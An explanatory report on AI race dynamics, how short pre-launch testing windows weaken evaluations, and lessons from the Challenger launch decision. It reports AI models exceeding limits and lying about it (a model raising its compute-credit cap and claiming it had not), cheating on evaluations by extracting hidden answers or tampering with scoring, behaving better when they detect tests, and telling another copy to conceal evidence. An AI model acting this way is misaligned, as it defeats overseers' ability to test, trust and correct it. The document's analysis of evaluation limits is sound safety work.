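Safety research can make a race more dangerous if it leads competitors to use a technology they had been holding back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine this effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which both states would suffer.

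In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states can hold off. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at once. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, although research that made the technology almost safe would lower it. Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

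Safety research can backfire in this way only if competitors have a more dangerous version that they have not yet deployed. Where enmity is high, states may already be deploying the most dangerous version they have, in which case any improvement in its safety helps. A laboratory that uses its strongest model for its own work is partly in that position. Better safeguards would make the internal use safer but might also bring forward a public release. Binder's timing model implies that publishing safety techniques carries a similar danger.

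Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a race is most dangerous when the teams are level. In the newer model, a state that is behind, hates losing and has a reasonable chance of success may deploy a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster, which is the safety argument for launching first. A follower too far behind to have a real chance tends to give up, and the race is then often at its safest.

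This makes it hard to say whether outsiders should help a lagging developer. Help could tempt a developer that had no hope of winning to take reckless risks, or it could make an already reckless one more careful by bringing it level with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that avoids some of this danger, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Competitors can sometimes keep such a bargain without anyone enforcing it, depending on the size of the gap between them.

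### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a regulator should stop developers from cutting corners. In their model, developers learn by imitating those who earn more. Careless developers are faster than careful ones by a factor of v, but they have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their earnings. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way, whether the regulator should step in depends on v and p.

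If both developers are careless, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Being careful is better for the pair when v(1 − p) is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Carefulness spreads on its own only at a higher risk, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half. In that case the condition is

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, developers benefit from taking the risk to gain speed, and regulation makes them worse off. Between the thresholds, developers cut corners although they would all do better by being careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, fear of a setback is enough to make them careful. In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize. Careful developers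 then tend to do well without regulation, and a regulator may sometimes do better to encourage risk.

These thresholds are based only on what happens to the developers. Han and colleagues report similar results when a setback also harms the other competitors, but a serious AI accident would harm people outside the race too. If each setback caused outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent, and regulation would be justified across most of the range where it is not justified under the original model.

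### An experiment with 340 players

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier choices and progress. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

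| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only winners could then suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

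In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 units in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. But a player whose rival always chose Safe could win by choosing Unsafe just once, and would average about 99 units even in the 90 per cent group. Each player therefore had good reason to choose Unsafe once, and their rival had the same reason to choose it slightly more often.

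Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that players facing a 90 per cent maximum would be more careful than those facing 60 per cent. They found no difference. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and the effect size was −0.03 (Cohen's d, where 0.2 counts as small). Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

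The group with a 10 per cent maximum chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference (d of 0.32 to 0.34). (One chart's caption gives the opposite direction, but the averages contradict it.) But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and its members differed from the others. About 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

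The finding in the paper's title came from a search for other patterns after the main predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

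The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant and is not significant in a slightly different analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but little to the idea that falling behind causes it.

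### How far laboratories resemble the players

The players were individuals competing for a few pounds over about twenty minutes. A laboratory has many people who can object to a launch, and its competitors, customers and regulators will remember what it did. Fernández Domingos and Han note that real races also involve more competitors, uncertain capabilities and concern for reputation. But a laboratory faces far larger rewards, and its managers may gain personally from speed, so the experiment could understate the temptation to rush as easily as overstate it.

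The quantities in the theoretical models are also hard to measure. Nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead into a value of Δ, or how much a given precaution slows development. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of added safety reduces performance by the same amount, but some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so a laboratory has no reason to skimp on it. The models best fit precautions that customers never notice, such as another month spent looking for rare but catastrophic failures.

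Staged release weakens the comparison further, because the model of Armstrong and colleagues, like Bostrom's, has only one launch. Coming second is also rarely a total loss when companies release new models every few months, which should keep enmity low. But when several laboratories release models in sequence, more of them have a chance to cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, every competitor takes fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

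Laboratories also suffer from their own accidents. The original model includes only a disaster that harms everyone equally, but a real company may lose customers, face lawsuits or attract stricter regulation after a much smaller failure. These risks give it a private reason for caution, as the risk of a setback does in the model of Han and colleagues. The incentive is strongest for failures that people can see and trace to one company. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, and damage to a company's reputation does not matter if nobody survives.

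The models are too optimistic because in them each team knows exactly how dangerous its own system is, while a real laboratory has only an estimate. If several laboratories are equally capable and equally concerned about safety, the one that most underestimates the danger will see the least need for precautions and probably finish first. A race can therefore end with an unusually dangerous launch even if every competitor would have stopped had it known the true risk.

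Reducing enmity is the remedy that depends least on these details, because it never raises the risk in the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A laboratory that would receive part of the profits from a rival's success, or have a say in how the rival used its system, would lose less by finishing second, so it could spend longer on testing.

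## What is lost when testing is cut short

In the race models, safety is a single quantity that each team sets. In a real laboratory, safety work before a launch consists of separate jobs, and a shorter schedule does not cut them all equally. A developer with two weeks can still run thousands of automated tests but may have no time to fix the faults they reveal.

### What testers do before a launch

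Capability tests measure how much harm a system could do if it had the wrong goals or the wrong user. When OpenAI was preparing o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the security company Pattern Labs tested it on hacking problems. OpenAI (2025) reported in its 16 April system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy problems, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones.

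Such scores show only the minimum a system can do. It might score higher with better tools, clearer instructions or extra training, so testers keep trying to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. METR tested o3 with simple supporting software and expected that more elicitation would raise its scores, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*.

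Other testers try to make the system misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. They may pose as criminals asking for help, or give the system a reason to break a rule and see what it does. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave a model a job that needed more than its limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one.

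Outside evaluators repeat or extend these tests, and they have less reason than the developer to hope the tests find no problems. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models.

The developer then has to fix the problems the testers found, by retraining the system or adding filters and monitoring. It also has to test again, because a fix may fail or cause a new problem.

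### Which steps need calendar time

Automated tests can run in parallel, and more computers make them faster. Red-teamers and outside evaluators can work at the same time as the developer's own staff. But designing a new kind of test takes thought and often experience with the system. Experts need time to read long transcripts, and a test of how an agent behaves over a week of continuous work takes a week. Developers can't repair a fault until someone finds it, and the final retest has to wait for the repair.

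Suppose capability tests take one week, red-teaming two, outside evaluation four, and repair and retesting one each. These jobs take nine weeks in sequence, or six if everything before the repair runs in parallel. A developer with only two weeks can finish its capability tests and red-teaming, but it has to halve the outside evaluation and skip the repair and retesting. Counting only completed tests would make its preparation look two-thirds done.

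Some faults also take a long time to find. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that testers did not discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities until two months into testing, according to Windows Central.

Developers can save time by giving testers a model that is still in training. Red-teamers tested a near-final version of o3-mini, and OpenAI may well have been right to judge that their results still held after small further improvements. Such judgements are least reliable when the late changes are repairs, because repairs are meant to alter the behaviour that the testers examined.

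### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails in a fraction f of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − f)^n

When f is 3/n, this chance is about 5 per cent. A run of n trials without a failure therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies this rule to a laboratory that runs 1,000 trials a day and sees no failures.

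| Length of testing | Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 1 in 2,333 | 429 |
| 20 days | 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 150 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 months | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 17 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But even if a week of tests finds no failures, a service with a million uses a day could still fail as many as 429 times a day. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a week of testing has an even chance of finding at least one failure, while thirty days has a 95 per cent chance.

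Published tests are often small. One category in OpenAI's standard refusal test for o3, extremist propaganda, had only 30 prompts. The model got a perfect score, but its true failure rate on such requests could still be nearly one in ten.

More computing power can partly make up for a shorter testing period. To rule out failure rates above one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day but three days at a million a day. Running trials that fast requires a program that can tell whether each one failed, and extra computers hardly help if an expert has to read every transcript. If the program misses half of the failures, n trials with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above about 6/n, twice the limit for a program that catches every failure.

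Suppose a failure appears on day 25 of a thirty-day test and the developer retrains the system to fix it. The earlier trials were of a different system, so strictly the test has to start again. The developer can judge that the change was small and the old results mostly still apply, but a fixed launch date five days away gives it a strong motive to reach that judgement.

Counting failure-free trials is not enough to show that a system is safe from catastrophe. Suppose a developer wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure in the first million uses. The failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 100 million, and confirming that would take 300 million trials without a failure, or more than 800 years at 1,000 a day. The developer therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as proof that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe or that safeguards would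 stop it. A safety case is meant to set out this evidence, but collecting it also takes time, and developers tend to neglect such work when their schedule is crowded.

### Why clean tests look better than they are

The rule of three applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves a situation that the testers never thought of, and the system always fails in it. Users would see 1,000 failures per million uses, ten times the limit implied by thirty days of testing without a failure. More trials of the same kind would never reveal the problem.

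Trials can also be harder than ordinary use. For one of its fairness tests of o3, OpenAI chose prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, then divided the measured bias by ten to compensate. Hard trials help find faults quickly, but estimating the real failure rate from them requires a guess about how much harder they were than ordinary use.

The trials may not be independent either. If 30,000 trials are 300 rewordings of each of 100 scenarios, and the system behaves the same way whatever the wording, the testers have run only about 100 independent trials. The limit is then 3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. Attackers can choose the wording that works and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

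A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. If it recognises 95 per cent of the trials and always behaves well in those, only 1,500 of 30,000 trials show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper limit that testing can place on its failure rate then rises from 100 per million uses to 2,000. If it recognises every trial, a clean result is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

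When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason substantially about the test environment. The model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

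METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's open misbehaviour. But if later models misbehave much less, METR will worry that training has taught them to avoid detection, partly because OpenAI reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before launch cannot determine whether this has happened, because investigators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Another month of the same tests would therefore be less useful than a month spent examining how the developer trained and monitored the model.

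### Bing in 2023

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and one day after Google announced a rival. Within days, users with early access published conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft responded publicly almost at once, explaining on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot and make it reply in a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it limited users to five questions per session. Microsoft also argued that it could not build such a product in the laboratory alone, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems would be impossible to discover there.

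Scott's claim is hard to accept for this fault, because Roose's conversation lasted about two hours and a paid tester could have had the same one before the launch. A user had already complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 about rude replies from a test version called Sydney. Microsoft later confirmed to the New York Times that it had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed them. A longer schedule would have helped only if somebody had used it to study long conversations or follow up complaints.

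### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. An OpenAI employee involved in the testing told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing was tight. The company said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

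The documents show that GPT-4o's testing took longer than "a single week" suggests. Red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March until late June, according to the system card, which the blogger miclchen cites in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. They started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for six weeks after it. Some of the later work concerned the new voice mode, which the public did not yet have. OpenAI published the system card in August, and METR's report on the model is dated 7 August. Outsiders therefore could not read the evidence for the decision to launch until nearly three months later.

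The press account and the documents can both be right, because they describe different tests. The week covered the company's formal tests of catastrophic risk, which were the most likely to stop the launch.

### o3 in 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI launched o3 five days later. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised the report and contrasted those few days with the six months of testing for GPT-4.

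The contrast between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 is probably too sharp. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 described the six months as time spent making the model safer, so they included fixes as well as tests. By 2025, OpenAI also had tests already built for earlier models. It reported that METR worked on o3 for 15 days, while METR said three weeks, but these are the same length if OpenAI counted working days. Other testers may still have had less than a week. In its complaint, METR did not mean that it had less time for o3 than for the earlier model o1, according to a correction to TechCrunch's account preserved in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

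The more serious allegation is that OpenAI left out tests it had promised to run. It had said it would check whether extra training on specialised data could make a model useful for, say, building biological weapons. Such a check requires custom data, further training and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required the extra training and that it documented its methods openly. Automation addresses the complaint that testing lasted only days, but it does not replace the missing tests on newer models.

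### How long outside evaluators get

miclchen collected the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for the list and its compiler checked only parts of it, so individual entries need some caution. It also leaves out launches for which nobody published a duration.

| Model and launch date | Evaluator | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
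| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
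| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Only GPT-5's evaluation comes close, as METR received a first version four weeks before the launch and spent three of those weeks on its evaluation. The table shows that testing periods of about a week remained common after the code was published, but it does not show a steady decline. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with any later OpenAI model listed.

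Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, using public benchmarks and standard prompts. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that broke. Short evaluations can overstate a danger or miss one, but superficial elicitation mostly makes a model look less capable than it is. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

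Evaluators' access to a model matters as much as the time they have to test it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers from those who can also retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. Evaluators limited to prompts may miss hidden behaviour however long they test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said its longest outside evaluation had lasted more than two weeks, with limits on the number of queries. OpenAI also kept the final say over what its system card reported. The Chinese company Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks without such limits but would not name its evaluators, and xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release.

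Evaluators also work on the developer's terms. METR signed a confidentiality agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in the system and strengthening it. This is the company's own account, and the time includes repairs as well as testing.

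Longer access has drawbacks too. Company staff have to supervise it, and it may delay the launch. The model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer alters its system. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. It would then be clear that a late repair is a reason to retest.

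### Has missing testing caused harm?

A harm can be traced to a missing test only if the test would have revealed the fault and the developer would then have fixed it or held back the launch. The accounts of Bing and o3 do not show this for any serious injury. Bing upset some users, and Microsoft contained the problem in ten days. METR caught o3 cheating, for instance by tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task. OpenAI already knew about the cheating when it launched the model, so it did not need more days of testing to discover it.

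The strongest attempt to link shortened testing to harm concerns GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death, but it acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

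A proper study of long conversations in spring 2024 might have exposed that weakness. But OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Raine's death to find it, and changed the model several times in that period. The rushed week may have contributed without being the main cause.

The 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside companies don't fit the pattern either, because they happened during tests. More testing in a poorly sealed environment would have increased the danger.

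There is little direct evidence that shortened testing has caused serious harm, and such evidence would be hard to obtain. Developers rarely publish lists of the tests they skipped, and people who use a model to commit a crime have good reason to hide it. Past models were also less capable than current ones, so their mostly survivable failures are weak evidence of what a missed fault would do in a system able to cause a catastrophe.

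### Learning from real users

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models to the public and learning from how people use and misuse them. It argued in 2023 that no laboratory could foresee all of those uses. The difference in scale supports this argument, since a service with a million uses a day provides as many trials in one day, all from real use, as the laboratory in the table runs in almost three years.

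Karnofsky (2024) similarly argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that companies should publish imperfect safety policies early and improve them with experience. He reasoned that well-grounded answers about AI risk might not be available until dangerous systems existed. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His argument is about policies and extends to AI systems only by analogy. A company can revise a weak policy before it does any damage, but may not have that chance with a weak AI system.

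Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses. Thirty days of laboratory trials would have about a one in four chance of revealing the fault, but a million daily users would together encounter it ten times a day. If the developer took ten days to notice and correct it, as Microsoft did with Bing, there would be about 100 failures. If each one is an insulting reply, finding the fault is worth 100 insults. If each has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, the expected number of deaths is one. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a global catastrophe, the launch risk is about 1 per cent.

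Developers can learn from failures after release only if someone notices them and they are small enough for people to survive and correct. The faults in Bing's chatbot were discovered quickly because users found them strange and posted them online. Users are less likely to notice a subtle error in code, and a person who gets useful help with a biological weapon will not report it to the developer.

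Even when users reveal a fault, the developer may not learn enough from it. Microsoft identified long conversations as a problem in February 2023, and two and a half years later OpenAI still described its safeguards as less reliable in them. A developer that launches early to learn needs staff and time to act on what it learns, and the competition that shortened its testing may leave it with neither. The developer can limit the harm by starting with a small staged release. A thousand users making ten requests a day would still provide 70,000 realistic trials in a week, more than twice as many as the laboratory runs in a month.

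## What is lost when judgement is rushed

Testing gives a developer evidence about a system, but people still have to decide whether the evidence justifies a launch. They can decide badly even after thorough testing, for example by trusting the wrong measurement or by putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. Shortening the tests leaves them with less evidence, but even with the same evidence they may make a worse decision if they have less time to discuss it.

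### Experiments on hurried decisions

The most consistent effect of a time limit is that people look at less information before they choose. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, an experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance, participants played two games about dividing money and could look up information before each choice. Under high time pressure they took about 1.1 seconds instead of 2.2, and looked at an average of 1.39 pieces of information instead of 2.17 in one game and 1.66 instead of 2.21 in the other. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites older research with similar findings. Edland and Svenson noted in a review that hurried people search less deeply across the alternatives, and Wright found in an experiment that they used fewer facts and relied more on the unfavourable ones.

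Searching less can lead to more mistakes. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 medical questions, each with three possible answers. They answered first without help or a time limit, then again with a search engine for medical literature and different amounts of time.

| Time pressure | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
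| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

At first, everyone did about as well as guessing. With the same search engine, the least hurried group then improved nearly three times as much as the most hurried one. They all had access to the evidence, but the hurried group had less time to find and use it.

The effect on risk-taking is less clear. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* and *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* both describe earlier results as mixed, so we can't assume that hurried people are always reckless. Haste may make people more sensitive to how a choice is described. People tend to avoid risks when they think about possible gains and accept risks when they think about possible losses, which psychologists call the framing effect. *How Time Pressure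 Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* found that this effect was larger under time pressure, and eye-tracking showed that hurried participants searched for less information. If the same is true of managers developing AI, those who hear that they are about to lose their lead will be more willing to take risks than those who hear that they could gain a safer system, and a tight deadline will widen the difference.

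Haste does little harm when more time would not produce more information, or when people can choose where to save time. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues in which participants had one time limit for a whole set of tasks and sensibly spent more of it on the harder ones. Experts can also decide well in seconds. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that quick judgements deserve trust when a situation follows regular patterns and the person has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but someone deciding whether to launch the first system of a new kind has neither regular patterns to rely on nor that kind of practice.

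Most of these experiments tested individuals who had seconds or minutes to make a low-stakes choice. A developer usually has days, a staff and written reports. The findings therefore apply best to the last hours before a launch, when new evidence arrives and a few people have to interpret it quickly.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the morning was unusually cold.

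Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned of the danger the day before. According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight were at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and soot blew past the first ring in two of that flight's joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

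At 8.45 that evening the engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. The NASA managers found weaknesses in the argument. Soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold was evidently not the only cause. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't because he didn't have the necessary data, which he had been trying to get since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

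George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers made the final decision, after one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about eleven o'clock Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

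The two sides also seem to have had different delays in mind. In an earlier call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, but Mulloy thought that a permanent 53-degree limit might stop the shuttle from flying until April.

### Who has to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, although contractors normally had to prove it was safe. Lund agreed, testifying that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he didn't notice the change until days later.

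The change was enough to reverse the decision without any new evidence. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. The shuttle stays on the ground if NASA requires 99 per cent confidence that the launch is safe, but flies if NASA requires 99 per cent confidence that the launch will fail. Any estimate between 1 and 99 per cent leads to opposite decisions under the two standards. Haste makes the choice of standard more important, because people with little time are more likely to end up with an estimate in that range.

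Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the cold would make the seals fail, because five of the six joints held even that day. A developer that requires its safety team to prove that an AI system will cause a catastrophe is also asking for the impossible.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986) show seal damage on only 4 of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, but on every colder launch. There had been 24 earlier flights, so three were in the colder group. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the seven damaged flights was about 1 in 58. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the investigators chose the dividing temperature after seeing the data. The Rogers Commission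 graphed the damaged flights alone, which makes the pattern hard to see, and also graphed them with the undamaged flights, which makes it plain.

### How much was schedule pressure to blame?

The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also noted with concern that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The Commission reported that NASA was planning 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained the system.

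In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the Challenger launch a mistake rather than misconduct, rejecting the usual view that managers under pressure knowingly risked seven lives. She studied NASA's internal documents and concluded that actions the presidential commission had treated as violations followed NASA's own rules.

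In Vaughan's account, the decision to launch Challenger began years earlier. Booster seals came back damaged from some flights. Each time, engineers and managers found a cause, made a repair, ran the calculations again and judged the risk acceptable. Several flights without damage usually followed and seemed to confirm the judgement. They came to accept more damage in small steps, none of which looked reckless. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. People outside the booster team rarely saw the pattern, because the shuttle had some 60 million parts and reviewers depended on each team's summary of its own work.

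Vaughan thinks schedule pressure influenced engineers as well as managers, and shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed safety against delay. It also directly weakened the engineers' case that evening. The Thiokol engineers set themselves a deadline of midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' own argument, which made the recommendation to wait look careless.

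More time helps only if people use it to look at the evidence differently. Vaughan's evidence on the Challenger launch makes it doubtful that one more day of deliberation would have been enough to stop it. The engineers had known about the cold-weather damage for a year but had never plotted all the flights by temperature. Vaughan thinks they had the data to stop the launch but followed their usual procedures, under which arguments needed numbers and an experienced engineer's unease counted for little.

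Some of the disagreement also went unnoticed because the meeting was held by telephone. During the private discussion, people at the other sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be called off. According to Vaughan, all but one of the engineers left the call expecting more seal damage but no catastrophe.

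NASA later made a similar mistake. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that at a NASA lunch after the accident investigation, a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

An AI company could slip into the same habit. A model might break a rule in testing, and staff might explain the failure, patch it and launch. If nothing terrible happens, the next such failure will seem more ordinary. Rivalry can encourage this habit, which can persist after the rival has gone.

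### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

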